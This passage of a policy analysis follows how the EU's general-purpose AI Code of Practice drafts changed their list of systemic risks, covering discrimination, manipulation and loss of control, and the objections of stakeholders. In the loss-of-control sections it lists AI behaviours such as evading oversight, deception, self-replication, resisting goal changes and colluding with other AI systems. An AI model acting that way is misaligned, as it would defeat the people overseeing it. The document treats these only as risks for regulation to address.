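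The distinction is sensible because a provider can test for tendencies in its model, while the law already holds an employer responsible for deliberate discrimination. But the same reasoning would apply to the CBRN and cyber entries, where malicious users are the main concern and the Chairs still expected providers to act. The difference may be that a weapons developer needs unusual capabilities from the model, while an employer who wants to discriminate needs very little help.

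The draft's first example of this risk is the widespread use of models in "high-stakes automated decision systems". That resembles CDT Europe's proposal to cover decisions with significant effects on people, but it is only an example, and the discrimination must still be illegal and affect people on a large scale.

#### Loss of human oversight

The second draft renamed loss of control "loss of human oversight" and described it more fully, as the inability to oversee and control powerful autonomous AI that may threaten public safety or cause other systemic risks. The examples are models that evade oversight, models with a tendency to deceive, and capabilities for automated AI research and development.

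Automated research therefore stayed on the list but no longer had its own entry. The Chairs also put it among the capabilities that can be sources of risk, which matches Hugging Face's view of it as a risk factor. ACM Europe TPC still complained in its *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2025) that the Chairs had not considered its request.

The change matters because Signatories had to define risk tiers for each risk they identified, including a tier at which the risk would be unacceptable. Automated research would need its own tiers if it were a separate risk, but could share the tiers for loss of human oversight if it were only an example of that risk. The new heading also seems to cover less. If a company's models double the speed of its research while its staff keep full control, there is no loss of oversight, but competitors and regulators may have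 half as much time to prepare for the results.

### What including a risk involved

The first draft left it unclear whether a Signatory could skip one of the listed risks as irrelevant to its model. The second draft ruled this out. It dropped the phrase "particularly relevant", and Signatories "commit to treating" the five listed risks as systemic risks and to including them in risk identification. The Chairs repeated the duty in Commitment 7.

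Under the second draft, the provider whose model only generates video would have to include CBRN risks. It would define tiers for them, examine how the model might contribute to an attack and estimate the level of risk. But the work could be brief, because under Commitment 10 the depth of evidence collection depends on the tier of risk and on how uncertain the provider is, and a provider may begin with a literature review or openly available tests. A few pages might be enough to show that the model offers no useful help with chemistry. The AI Office could then read the provider's reasons and challenge them, whereas under the first draft the provider might not have mentioned CBRN risks at all.

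Providers had much more freedom over risks beyond the five. In the second draft, the Chairs proposed performance indicators for many commitments, but none for Commitment 3 or 7. An indicator elsewhere in the draft measured the percentage of identified risks for which the provider had defined an unacceptable tier, with a target of 100%. A provider that identified only the five selected risks could reach that target with less work than one that looked for others.

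### Additional risks, and how far they bound Signatories

Section 3.3 replaced the first draft's single optional sentence with three groups of "additional risks for consideration":

- **Infrastructure and reliability:** major accidents, harm from malfunction or bias, interference with critical infrastructure, harm from a model's control of physical systems, and single points of failure where many systems rely on a few models.
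- **Fundamental rights:** privacy infringements, surveillance, and illegal or otherwise harmful content, including child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.
- **Other large-scale harm:** any other serious damage, for instance to health, democracy or the economy. The Chairs kept most of the first draft's examples and added non-human welfare.

The second draft's list includes many of the respondents' concerns. The Chairs answered their own question about sexual abuse material by placing it in the second group. Single points of failure cover much of what ALLAI meant by dependence on a few models, and the kind of outage that worried Hugging Face. Biased output that is harmful but legal could fall under "harm caused by model malfunction or bias". The list does not name job losses, unfair competition or companies that are too big to fail.

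How seriously a provider had to take these risks depends on which part of the draft it follows. In Section 3.3, Signatories "commit to considering" them. In Commitment 7, the Chairs only "invited" Signatories to draw on them. The wording is also inconsistent for two other parts of the taxonomy:

| Part of the taxonomy | Wording in Commitment 3 | Wording in the later commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Ten considerations (3.1) | "encouraged to use" | Commitment 7: commit to "referring to and using" |
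| Selected risks (3.2) | commit to treating as systemic and including | Commitment 7: commit to including |
| Additional risks (3.3) | "commit to considering" | Commitment 7: "invited to draw from" |
| Sources of risk (3.4) | "commit to considering" | Commitment 8: "may consider" |

The later text is weaker on additional risks and sources but stronger on the ten considerations. This looks more like a drafting accident than a decision to relax the rules. The Chairs admitted in their opening statement that they had focused on individual commitments instead of making all parts of the Code fit together.

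A Signatory that wanted to do less could argue that Section 3.3 only lists the additional risks and that the instruction is in Commitment 7, since Section 3.3 itself refers to Commitment 7 for how to consider them. The AI Office could answer by citing a recital under which Signatories interpret every commitment as intended to ensure "the most effective assessment and mitigation of systemic risks". It could add that "commit to considering" would be meaningless if a Signatory could ignore the list. Neither argument is decisive. In its *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a group of model providers asked the Chairs to resolve the matter by labelling Sections 3.3 and 3.4 as voluntary.

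Even the stronger wording requires little of providers. A provider can consider privacy infringements, conclude in one sentence that they are not a systemic risk of its model, and analyse them no further. The weaker wording does not require that written conclusion, which is useful because it gives the AI Office something to question, especially if the model later reveals people's personal data. If a provider did identify an additional risk as systemic, it would have to define tiers for it and analyse it in the same way as the five selected risks.

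Commitment 7 also invites Signatories to involve outside experts, civil society, academics and governments in identifying further risks, making a "best-effort" to hear from a diverse range of people. Outsiders could then raise risks that the Chairs had left off the mandatory list, but only at companies that chose to ask them.

### The Chairs' explanation and the AI Office's note

In a box after Commitment 3, the Chairs described the ten considerations as their main change. They wanted to make clear which risks would form the "immediate basis" for identification, while leaving providers "significant flexibility" to add risks and sources as these emerged or became better defined. They also explained that capabilities are not risks in themselves. The second draft shortened the heading "dangerous model capabilities" to "model capabilities", and a note stated that a model with such capabilities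 does not necessarily pose a systemic risk. This partly addressed the professional society's complaint about forecasting, although long-horizon planning stayed on the list.

The Chairs did not explain in the box why they had limited discrimination to model propensities, removed misinformation or merged automated research into loss of oversight. Readers could try to infer the reasons from the ten considerations, but the Chairs did not say which consideration decided which change. A second box, on Commitments 7 to 9, covers the process. The Chairs wanted the process to match existing risk management standards without fixing every step, because they thought a rigid procedure would not suit the unusual problems of general-purpose models.

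The AI Office added a note at the start of Commitment 3. It accepted that the Act expects codes of practice to help identify systemic risks and build a taxonomy. But systemic risk is also a basic concept in the Act, and the AI Office wanted a uniform interpretation for all providers, "beyond Signatories of the Code". It therefore said that some of the considerations and the lists in Sections 3.2 and 3.3 "might ultimately be better placed in related AI Office guidelines".

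The AI Office had a reasonable argument, because a company that refused to sign the Code could claim that the five selected risks were just something its competitors had agreed to. Guidelines would set out the regulator's reading of the Act for every provider, including those that had not signed. They would also let the AI Office change the list directly, without going through the Chairs and their working groups. That might make updates faster, but it would give companies and civil-society groups less assurance of a say in them.

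Moving the lists would also have left Commitment 7 incomplete, because its duty to include the selected risks refers to Section 3.2. The Chairs would have had to either refer Signatories to guidelines that did not yet exist or let each provider choose its own risks. The AI Office did not say when it would decide, so participants had until 15 January 2025 to comment on the five risks without knowing whether those risks would stay in the Code.

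## What did the third draft make mandatory, and what did it make optional?

In January and February 2025, companies and industry bodies asked the Chairs to narrow the rules on systemic risk, while civil-society groups wanted firmer duties on fundamental rights. In the third draft, published on 11 March, the Chairs reduced the compulsory risks from five to four by moving discrimination to the list of risks that a Signatory has to select only under certain conditions.

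### Responses to the second draft

The European Commission scheduled Working Group 2's discussion of the second draft for 15 January, the day written comments were due, so the group met before the Chairs could have read most of the comments.

A group of model providers asked the Chairs to remove large-scale discrimination from the list. Their *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* argued that this risk is not specific to a model's high-impact capabilities, and that it depends heavily on how a customer deploys the model, which makes it "especially difficult to measure at the model layer". According to the paper, the Chairs had themselves suggested the removal in an open question on the feedback form.

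The paper does not name the companies behind it. Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025), an entry in the German lobbying register, shows that Google Germany filed the paper and sent it to the federal digital ministry on 25 February, two weeks before the third draft came out.

The companies' point about measurement is only partly right. A provider can give its model thousands of CVs that are identical except for the name and check whether the rankings change. But the second draft's entry covered only large-scale discrimination, and this test can't show how many employers will use the model or whether they will follow its rankings.

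Another industry paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, does not mention discrimination but makes a broader version of the argument about deployment. It asks the Chairs to limit risk evaluation and mitigation to what a provider can do with the model alone. The Act's rules on high-risk systems, which cover AI products for sensitive uses such as hiring, already deal with risks from the finished system. ACM Europe TPC's main recommendation was similar. It wanted the Code either to cover only the development and release of models or to give companies that deploy them proper representation in the working groups.

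The trade association ACT | The App Association wrote on the European Commission's feedback form that the measures should focus on foreseeable risks and avoid "hypothetical scenarios that impose unnecessary burdens". It was mainly worried about small companies, few of which are likely to train models large enough for these rules to apply.

Civil-society groups, by contrast, wanted stricter rules. CAIDP counted 30 uses of the phrase "are encouraged" in the second draft and asked the Chairs to replace such wording with firm requirements. It also wanted providers to publish their risk assessments, and repeated its request for an entry on large-scale violations of fundamental rights.

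In its *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*, the legal website MediaLaws questioned why Signatories "commit to treating" some risks as systemic but only "commit to considering" others. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights alongside public health and security, so MediaLaws saw no good reason to give most rights the weaker wording. It also doubted that a company should decide whether something threatens fundamental rights or society as a whole, especially with so little guidance.

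MediaLaws argued that even the compulsory entry on manipulation left providers too much room for judgement. It cited Romania's annulled election, in which pro-Russian campaigns allegedly used TikTok to influence voters. That case shows how hard it is to establish that someone has manipulated an election. But a provider has to assess whether its model could help someone do so, which it can investigate without deciding what happened in Romania.

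Küsters (2025), in *Next Steps in Addressing Systemic AI Risk*, called the second draft a significant improvement but still found some of its language ambiguous. MediaLaws was less hopeful about what would come next, citing a comment to the news service MLex by an expert working on the third draft, who expected growing political pressure to weaken or even abolish the AI Act. This prediction concerned the whole law and does not show that anyone pressed the Chairs to change the list of risks.

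### From including risks to selecting them

In December, the AI Office had considered moving the lists of risks out of the Code and into its own guidelines. The Chairs kept them in the Code, as Appendix 1 of the safety and security section. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the guidelines the AI Office was still planning would explain, for example, what counts as a general-purpose model and who counts as its provider. The announcement leaves room for other topics but does not mention the lists of risks.

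Under Commitment II.3 of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, risk identification means "selecting and further characterising" the systemic risks that are "significant enough to warrant further assessment and mitigation". Measure II.3.1 covers selection, and Measure II.3.2 covers the further description of each selected risk. The four parts of Appendix 1 have different functions in this process:

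| Part of Appendix 1 | Contents | What a Signatory does with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | four types of systemic risk | selects all of them |
| 1.2 | other types of risk, in three groups | considers them "as appropriate" when looking for further systemic risks |
| 1.3 | six features of systemic risks | considers them "as appropriate" when looking for further systemic risks |
| 1.4 | 35 sources of risk | may consider them during selection, and must use them to describe every selected risk |

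The question of whether a risk is "significant enough" arises only for risks outside the four compulsory types. The Commitment applies "as specified in the Measures", and under Measure II.3.1 Signatories "shall select" those four types, without exceptions. A provider whose model only generates video must therefore still assess the model's contribution to chemical weapons, however small.

The third draft is also clearer than the second, which had conflicting instructions on additional risks. In their summary of changes, the Chairs said respondents had asked for more clarity about the scope and process of risk identification. The Chairs wanted to guide Signatories while keeping the work "practical and feasible".

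### The four compulsory risks

Every Signatory has to select these types of systemic risk:

- cyber offence, where a model's capabilities could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks
- CBRN risks, including accidents as well as attacks
- harmful manipulation, where a model enables the targeted distortion of people's behaviour and this causes significant harm on a large scale
- loss of control, where people cannot oversee and control autonomous models

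The cyber entry now lists several ways a model might contribute, such as finding vulnerabilities automatically, writing code to exploit them and scaling up an attack. The CBRN entry covers models that make it much easier for a malicious beginner to obtain a weapon, as well as models that help a skilled group do more damage with one. It no longer contains the second draft's note protecting legitimate research.

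#### Manipulation

The Chairs rewrote the entry on manipulation more than any other. The December draft gave election interference and coordinated campaigns that distort public debate as examples. The March draft concentrated on a model that leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise make, particularly over several turns of conversation. The new examples were large-scale fraud, the manipulation of people who make high-stakes decisions, and the exploitation of people because of protected characteristics, such as ethnicity or disability.

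A chatbot that gains thousands of pensioners' trust over several weeks and persuades them to transfer their savings clearly fits this description. Crude false posts about a candidate, already a doubtful case under the second draft, fit less well because they aren't aimed at a particular reader and involve no conversation. The Chairs put "risk to democratic processes" and "false content" on the optional list. A campaign tailored to individual voters could still count as harmful manipulation, but the provider would have to decide that without an election example in the entry.

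The Chairs also added a rule of thumb that could make the entry very broad. Under this rule, the risk exists unless the provider can rule out, "without reasonable doubt", that an AI system built on its model could use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The entry takes these techniques from the Commission's guidelines on AI practices that the Act prohibits. The company that builds or uses the system need not intend to manipulate anyone. Few providers of a capable language model could rule this risk out, since almost any such model can write a deceptive message. Providers would therefore find it hard to dismiss the risk at the start, although they may later find that it is low.

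#### Loss of control

"Loss of human oversight" became "loss of control" again because respondents had found the original name clearer. The entry now lists many more capabilities and tendencies, among them self-replication, deception and resistance to changes in a model's goals. It also mentions several possible causes, such as technical failures and deliberate changes to a model. A provider's assessment therefore has to consider people who remove the safeguards as well as a model that escapes control by its own actions.

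The Chairs kept automated AI research in this entry but now explained that the danger is autonomous research that could lead unpredictably to new high-risk models without adequate mitigations. This partly answers ACM Europe TPC's objection that faster research is good for science, because research that is merely faster no longer fits the description. A company also has less reason to ignore automated research just because its staff can still switch the models off, since the description may still apply if the models produce a much more capable successor before anyone has prepared safeguards for it.

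#### Changing the list

The compulsory list stays the same regardless of which models are the most advanced. Signatories would still have to select cyber offence if small models became good at writing malware, even though someone might then argue that the risk was no longer "specific to" high-impact capabilities. The disadvantage is that new dangers are not added to the list automatically.

In Appendix 2, the Chairs recommended that the AI Office encourage a full review of the Code every two years. They also proposed faster emergency updates to prevent an imminent threat of large-scale, irreversible harm. This partly answers ALLAI's question of how the AI Office would keep the taxonomy current, but companies would still have to sign whatever changes a review produced. Until then, a new risk could become compulsory for a particular model only if it met the conditions for selecting other risks.

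### Why the Chairs removed discrimination

Of the second draft's five compulsory risks, only large-scale illegal discrimination was left off the new list. It now appears in Appendix 1.2 as "risk to non-discrimination", one of several examples of risks to fundamental rights. The Chairs dropped the words "large-scale" and "illegal", which CDT Europe had objected to in the first draft, but they also made the risk optional. CDT Europe and others protested against the draft's treatment of fundamental rights, for example in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025).

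In the summary of changes, the Chairs gave two reasons for the shorter list, without naming discrimination. They had "sharpened" it to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and they considered some of the omitted risks serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They mentioned the Act's chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act (which regulates online platforms) and the Digital Markets Act (which limits the market power of the largest ones). The Digital Markets Act has little to do with discrimination, so the Chairs were presumably explaining several omissions at once.

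The first reason depends on the narrow reading of "specific to". Under that reading, the Chairs had a good case for leaving out discrimination. But Recital 110 mentions harmful bias, and the Chairs did not explain how the recital fits with their reading, even though they cited it in the appendix as relevant legal text.

The second reason is that a duty on the model provider could reduce bias for every company that builds on the model. Suppose 50 companies build recruitment software on the same model, which ranks people with foreign-sounding names lower. Under the rules on high-risk systems, each company has to deal with bias in its own product. It knows which jobs and applicants the software will handle, so its tests may reveal more than the model provider's would. But it probably cannot retrain the model, and all 50 companies would have to find and correct the same fault separately.

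Overlap with another part of the Act also cannot have been enough by itself to remove a risk from the compulsory list. The Act already prohibits certain manipulative AI systems, but manipulation was still a compulsory risk, and the Chairs used the guidelines on that prohibition to explain it. They must have thought that manipulation is more closely tied to advanced capabilities than bias is, or that existing rules cover it less fully. The first explanation seems more likely, since highly capable models may be much better at persuading people, while bias does not require much capability.

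Discrimination remained partly in the compulsory part of the assessment. A model that exploits people because of their ethnicity may fall under harmful manipulation, and discriminatory bias is still on the list of sources in Appendix 1.4. But the model in the recruitment example doesn't manipulate anyone, so the provider would have to select discrimination only if that risk met the conditions for other systemic risks.

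### When a Signatory has to select other risks

Appendix 1.2 divides the optional risks into three groups that follow the wording of Article 3(65):

- risks to public health, safety or public security, such as major accidents and damage to critical infrastructure
- risks to fundamental rights, such as freedom of expression, non-discrimination and privacy, as well as child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images
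- risks to society as a whole, such as harm to the environment, non-human welfare, financial stability or democratic processes, and illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising or false content

The list contains only examples. It no longer names single points of failure, although these could come under risks to critical sectors. Control of physical systems, which the second draft listed as an additional risk, now appears only as a source of risk.

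These risks are only partly optional, although the heading describes them as "for potential consideration". Under Measure II.3.1, a Signatory "shall additionally select" another systemic risk if it is reasonably foreseeable that the model will pose that risk and the risk is specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

Foreseeability is an objective test, so a provider could breach the Measure by failing to notice a risk that it should have foreseen. To decide what is foreseeable, the provider takes into account, "as appropriate", Appendices 1.2 and 1.3 and other relevant information. The Measure mentions risks that similar models have shown, the latest research, and the views of experts and groups likely to be affected. Those groups can supply evidence, but the provider does not have to consult them each time.

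The condition about high-impact capabilities rules out much more. Suppose research shows that trading agents built on leading models tend to sell the same assets at the same time. A provider of such a model could reasonably foresee a risk to financial stability but might still decline to select it, arguing that much simpler trading programs can also cause a sudden crash. The AI Office could answer that advanced models create a different risk if they plan ahead, act without supervision and respond to one another in ways that simple programs cannot. The third draft does not specify how much worse a known risk must become before it counts as specific to advanced models.

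Several of the listed examples, such as non-consensual intimate images and hateful content, might fail this condition because weaker models can produce them too. The opening sentence of Appendix 1.2 fits this, since it refers to types of risk "from which systemic risks may arise". A Signatory could therefore consider the whole list carefully and select nothing from it without breaking the Code.

The Chairs' explanation also sounds more permissive than the Measure. In the summary below Appendix 1.2, they wrote about additional risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". But Measure II.3.1 uses "shall", so providers have no such choice once both conditions hold. The Measure's wording should count for more than a comment on the changes, but a company looking for the least demanding interpretation could cite the comment.

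The Chairs wanted to avoid fixing an "inappropriately small set" of systemic risks while so much was uncertain. They also pointed out that Measure II.8.3 requires Signatories to document their selection in the Model Report they send to the AI Office for each model. The AI Office can check this report if a provider selects only the four compulsory risks.

A Signatory that selects an additional risk still has less to do for it. Measure II.1.2 requires criteria for deciding whether each selected risk is acceptable, but the Chairs made measurable risk tiers compulsory only for the four types in Appendix 1.1, after respondents told them that tiers might not suit other risks. The second draft would have required a provider that identified a privacy risk to define tiers for it. Under the third, the provider could use another kind of criterion, such as a written description of the privacy violations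 it would not accept.

### Six of the ten considerations

The third draft kept six of the second draft's ten considerations in Appendix 1.3, under the heading "Nature of systemic risks". They are specificity to the most advanced capabilities, significant impact, high velocity, compounding or cascading harm, irreversibility and asymmetric impact.

This appendix omits the consideration about a model's reach and its effects on health, safety, rights or society. The three groups of optional risks still cover most of it, but reach is no longer listed as a separate reason for selecting a risk.

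The Chairs removed all three practical considerations: coverage in international frameworks, whether providers can assess the risk, and established practice. They explained that these might change and might depend on a Signatory's circumstances. As a result, a provider that discovers a new danger no longer has to consider whether international frameworks cover it or whether anyone knows how to measure it. The third draft keeps the second draft's recital on the precautionary principle.

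The six remaining features apply only to selecting other risks. The Chairs did not use them to explain why the four compulsory types were on the list, so respondents had less basis than in December for arguing that a type should be added or removed.

The features also differ in weight, although the appendix presents them in one list. Under Measure II.3.1, a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities to qualify, but it does not have to be fast. A provider that gave all six features equal weight might select a fast, irreversible and widespread harm that ordinary models also cause, even though the Measure would not require it to do so.

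### Sources of risk and the first scenarios

Appendix 1.4 lists 13 model capabilities, nine propensities and 13 affordances or contextual factors. The propensities include colluding with other AI systems and "lawlessness", which roughly means acting without reasonable regard for legal duties or other people's legal interests. Long-horizon planning is still among the capabilities, although ACM Europe TPC complained that ordinary businesses use it too.

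The number of users also remained on the list, although the model providers had objected in their position paper that documenting "model reach" confused the number of users with the risk from the model itself. The number of users can still affect how much harm a fault causes. A harmful tendency that appears once in a million conversations may never show up in a small company's product, but could appear every day in a service with tens of millions of users.

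Signatories may use the sources when selecting risks, but they must use them under Measure II.3.2 to develop at least one "systemic risk scenario" for each selected risk. Scenarios were not part of identification in the earlier drafts. In the first draft, Signatories worked out the pathways from a model to a risk later, during risk analysis. The Chairs moved this work earlier so that Signatories would understand each risk better before measuring it, and to connect identification and analysis more smoothly.

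ACT had asked the Chairs to avoid hypothetical scenarios, but the glossary defines a systemic risk scenario as a "hypothetical factual scenario". Still, each scenario must account for reasonably foreseeable uses and misuses, which excludes some of the speculation that worried ACT. Providers must also write scenarios for compulsory risks that seem remote from their models. The provider of the video generator would have to describe at least one way its model could contribute to a CBRN attack or accident, perhaps by producing a convincing visual guide to laboratory work. Under Measure II.4.4, it would then need no more than a simple but rigorous test, provided the results conclusively ruled out the level of risk in question.

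## Why did civil-society groups and companies object to the third draft?

Civil-society groups wanted the third draft's compulsory list of risks to include discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights. Several companies and trade associations wanted the list to be even shorter. Their most common request was for the Chairs to narrow or remove harmful manipulation.

Much of the industry criticism was about issues other than risk identification. Boniface de Champris of CCIA, a lobby group for technology companies, told Euronews that "serious issues remain" and named copyright, transparency and external assessment. Fifteen digital associations complained about heavy reporting duties in the open letter *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025), but did not mention which risks providers have to assess. Consumer groups were more concerned with the lists of risks, and BEUC made the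 risk taxonomy one of the two main points in its response.

### The negotiators' letter

On 25 March, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They included Brando Benifei, who had been the European Parliament's lead negotiator, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states during Spain's presidency of the Council. The other six had worked on the law for political groups ranging from the centre-right to the Greens.

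In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues objected that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary". They wrote that the negotiators had never intended this. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers see EU legislators raise ‘great concern’* (2025) that they also thought any ranking of systemic risks contradicted the Act.

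The negotiators described the Act as working in two steps. First, a model is classified as posing systemic risk, based on its capabilities or reach, either by the Commission or because it passes the computing threshold. Its provider must then assess all its systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights. The negotiators thought the Chairs had confused the two steps by using capabilities, a test the Act uses to classify models, to decide which risks providers must assess.

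Suppose the Commission classifies a model as having systemic risk because a huge number of businesses use it, although it is not among the most capable. Under the third draft, its provider would have to select the four compulsory risks but could decline to select any others, because those had to be specific to high-impact capabilities, which the model lacks. The model's wide use, the reason the Commission classified it, would therefore add no risks to the assessment.

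This is a serious problem for the third draft, but the letter does not quote or explain the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities", which appear in both the draft and the Act's definition of systemic risk. So the Chairs had not simply moved a test for models into the rules on risks.

"Entirely voluntary" was also an exaggeration, since a Signatory still had to select any foreseeable risk specific to its model's high-impact capabilities. The negotiators cited the appendix, whose heading does make these risks sound optional, but not the measure that contains this duty.

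They also made the constitutional argument that a code of practice cannot narrow what the legislature agreed, because EU case law reserves the essential rules of a law for the legislature. The Chairs could have answered that a voluntary code leaves the Act unchanged, but in practice the AI Office would find it awkward to penalise a company for leaving out a risk that an officially approved code had called optional.

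The negotiators' account is useful evidence of what the compromise meant, but EU courts interpret a law mainly through its wording, context and purpose. The eight also did not speak for the whole Parliament. When Benifei raised similar concerns in a committee on 28 April, some members warned that overregulation could make Europe less competitive, according to the *AIG Newsletter 5 May 2025* (2025) from the Austrian Federal Economic Chamber (WKO).

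### Is discrimination specific to high-impact capabilities?

A week before the letter, CDT Europe had published a legal analysis of the wording that the negotiators had not addressed. The group objected that a provider would consider fundamental rights only after a model passed two tests. The model had to qualify as one with systemic risk, and the provider then had to find a causal link between the model's most advanced capabilities and the particular risk. Biased output from a very capable model could fail the second test because weaker models are biased too.

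CDT Europe's argument started from the Act's definition of systemic risk, which names fundamental rights. But the definition also requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, so an effect on fundamental rights is not enough on its own.

Some risks to fundamental rights probably meet the capability condition. For example, a very capable model might identify an anonymous critic of the government by piecing together thousands of scattered posts, which a weaker model could not do. Naming fundamental rights in the definition therefore serves a purpose even if ordinary bias falls outside it. Recital 110 is better evidence for including discrimination, because it explicitly mentions harmful bias.

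CDT Europe also argued that discrimination can grow with a model's capabilities. It cited research finding that larger models understood African-American English better but could also be more prejudiced against it. A model has to recognise a dialect before it can treat its speakers differently, so better language skills may make this kind of bias possible.

This finding is the kind of evidence a provider should look for under the broader reading of "specific to", but under the narrow reading it helps only if the weaker models show no such prejudice. Research on one American dialect also cannot show that bias in general increases with capability, and some biases may shrink as models improve.

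The narrow reading is also hard to reconcile with the compulsory list. Weaker models can write phishing emails and simple malware, yet nobody proposed removing cyber offence from the list. The Chairs had addressed this by describing the risk as large-scale, sophisticated attacks, which need more capable models. They could have described discrimination similarly, for example as bias in decisions that organisations let a model make alone because it is so capable. An employer would probably not let a weak model reject applicants without a human check, but might let an advanced one. Nobody would then be there to notice the advanced model's bias, even if it were no more biased than the weak one.

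More broadly, CDT Europe proposed judging risks by the scale of a model's impact as well as its new capabilities. It pointed out that the Act treats systemic risks as increasing with both capabilities and reach. A model that thousands of companies build on can spread an old problem much further than a small model can. But the definition already covers reach in a separate condition. If wide use were enough to make a risk "specific to" high-impact capabilities, those words would add nothing. CDT Europe had a good case against the narrow reading, but a weaker one for disregarding the capability condition.

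Two of its other arguments came from elsewhere in the Act:

- Providers must report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU rules protecting fundamental rights. It would be odd if a provider had to report such a breach afterwards but did not have to look for the risk beforehand.
- The Commission may write its own rules if technical standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. CDT Europe found it "perplexing" that the same failure would be acceptable in the Code.

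Both arguments show that the legislature cared about fundamental rights, but neither provision defines systemic risk. CAIDP called the optional status of these risks "UNACCEPTABLE" and relied on a different provision, Article 56(4). Under that paragraph, the AI Office and the AI Board must aim for codes that have clear objectives and take due account of everyone's interests, including those of affected people. It does not specify which risks a code must make compulsory, so it supports CAIDP's objection less than Recital 110 would.

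### Would other laws cover the missing risks?

The Chairs had justified the shorter list partly by pointing to other laws. CDT Europe went through these laws one by one and argued that each leaves gaps:

| Law | Why it might not cover risks from the model |
|---|---|
| AI Act rules on AI systems | Many products built on a model are not high-risk. Makers of high-risk products only have to manage risks that they can reasonably reduce through the product's design or by providing technical information. |
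| General Data Protection Regulation | Whether it applies to a model depends on a case-by-case judgement of whether the model is anonymous, and regulators have left much of the detail to providers. |
| Digital Services Act | Its duty to assess risks to fundamental rights applies only to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. |
| Digital Markets Act | It applies only to large companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights. |

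The gap in the rules on high-risk systems matters most for discrimination. CDT Europe argued that a company that builds a recruitment product on a biased model may have no duty to deal with the model's bias, since redesigning the product is unlikely to change the model. This slightly overstates the problem, because the company could remove applicants' names before the model processes their CVs, or switch to another model. But CDT Europe also noted that the draft did not require model providers to tell such companies what they had done to detect bias, so a company could be responsible for a fault without knowing whether the provider had checked for it.

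The Chairs' best answer is that a gap in other laws does not make a risk systemic. If the definition excludes ordinary bias, the legislature would have to fill the gap. But this answer relies entirely on the capability condition and makes the existence of other laws almost irrelevant. The draft's critics, though they opposed the draft, similarly gave little weight to other laws. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter to Virkkunen from a group of organisations and academics, argued that providers must assess every systemic risk, whether or not someone else also has a duty to assess it.

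### What the optional list meant in practice

The letter's signatories included the children's rights group 5Rights, the free-expression group Article 19 and CDT Europe. They feared that providers would choose which risks to identify instead of investigating them under the Code's guidance. Outside assessors would then examine only the risks the provider had selected, and the provider could argue that it did not have to share information about the others with companies building on its model.

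CDT Europe was especially concerned about the loss of risk tiers. The draft required tiers only for the compulsory risks, and paired them with a process for deciding not to release a model whose safeguards were inadequate. CDT Europe wanted this kind of limit for fundamental rights. For example, a provider might refuse to release a model that recommended otherwise identical job applicants at clearly different rates depending on their names. But it would be hard to set one limit for every use, because a difference that hardly matters in film recommendations could be illegal in hiring.

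Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 questioned the other condition for selecting an optional risk, that it be foreseeable. "But what is foreseeable?" she asked in *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl. She expected model providers to decide this for themselves. The AI Office could disagree with a provider's decision, but it would first have to notice the missing risk. It would probably have to do so from the provider's own report, and the provider would have little reason to draw attention to the omission.

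The critics also argued that the draft followed existing company practice too closely. The Chairs' online explainer had described the safety section as building on frameworks that many companies already used. According to *Civil society's urgent warning*, only one of the frameworks the explainer cited meaningfully tried to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. Its signatories pointed out that Meta's and Google's frameworks left out bias and discrimination.

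They contrasted this with the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review published in January 2025, which described biased output, privacy violations, scams and sexual abuse imagery as well-established harms. CDT Europe used the same report to call the Code an outlier. It also wrongly claimed that the draft left out environmental risks altogether, when they were on the optional list. The evidence for the harms described in the report is strong, but it does not meet the capability condition. Some of those harms are well established because less advanced models have been causing them for years.

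The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that also signed the letter, had been more positive in its first response. Its director, Gaia Marcus, called the draft "significant progress" and saw value in turning scattered company practices into a shared standard. But she regretted that the Chairs had narrowed the range of risks and "considerably diluted" the safeguards since the first draft, and she thought the Code would work more as a compliance tool than as a way to raise safety standards.

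Marcus compared general-purpose models to car engines. Regulators set safety standards for an engine instead of certifying every type of car that contains it. The comparison works well for a bias that appears in every product built on a model, but less well for a harm that depends on one product's design, just as engine standards do not prevent faulty brakes.

Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the drafting process on 2 April. Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations* reports that the group left over missing safeguards for the right to information and the technology industry's "overwhelming influence". The group's director general, Thibaut Bruttin, complained that the Code did not contain "a single concrete provision" against the dangers AI poses to reliable information, as De La Feld reported in *Key part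 of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (2025).

That claim was too strong, since the compulsory entry on harmful manipulation could cover some deliberate disinformation campaigns. But it would not cover a model that invents news when people ask about current events, because the model is not manipulating anyone. False content was on the optional list, and invented news would have trouble meeting the capability condition because weaker models probably invent facts more often.

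Other groups stayed, though they expected little. Van der Geest recalled that organisers of the March civil-society workshop told participants that only minor changes were still possible. An unnamed representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that taking part allowed the drafters to "rubber stamp" the result, but that leaving might make the minimum requirements even weaker.

### Industry objections to the compulsory risks

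The new lists had some industry support. The German internet association eco, which has about 1,000 members, praised the focus on high-impact capabilities in its *Positionpaper on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It thought the draft had narrowed the risks without abandoning the aim of safe and reliable AI. It also welcomed the rules for selecting risks because they dealt with some of the problems of assessing a risk from the model alone. Its main complaint about risk identification was that the description of harmful manipulation was too broad.

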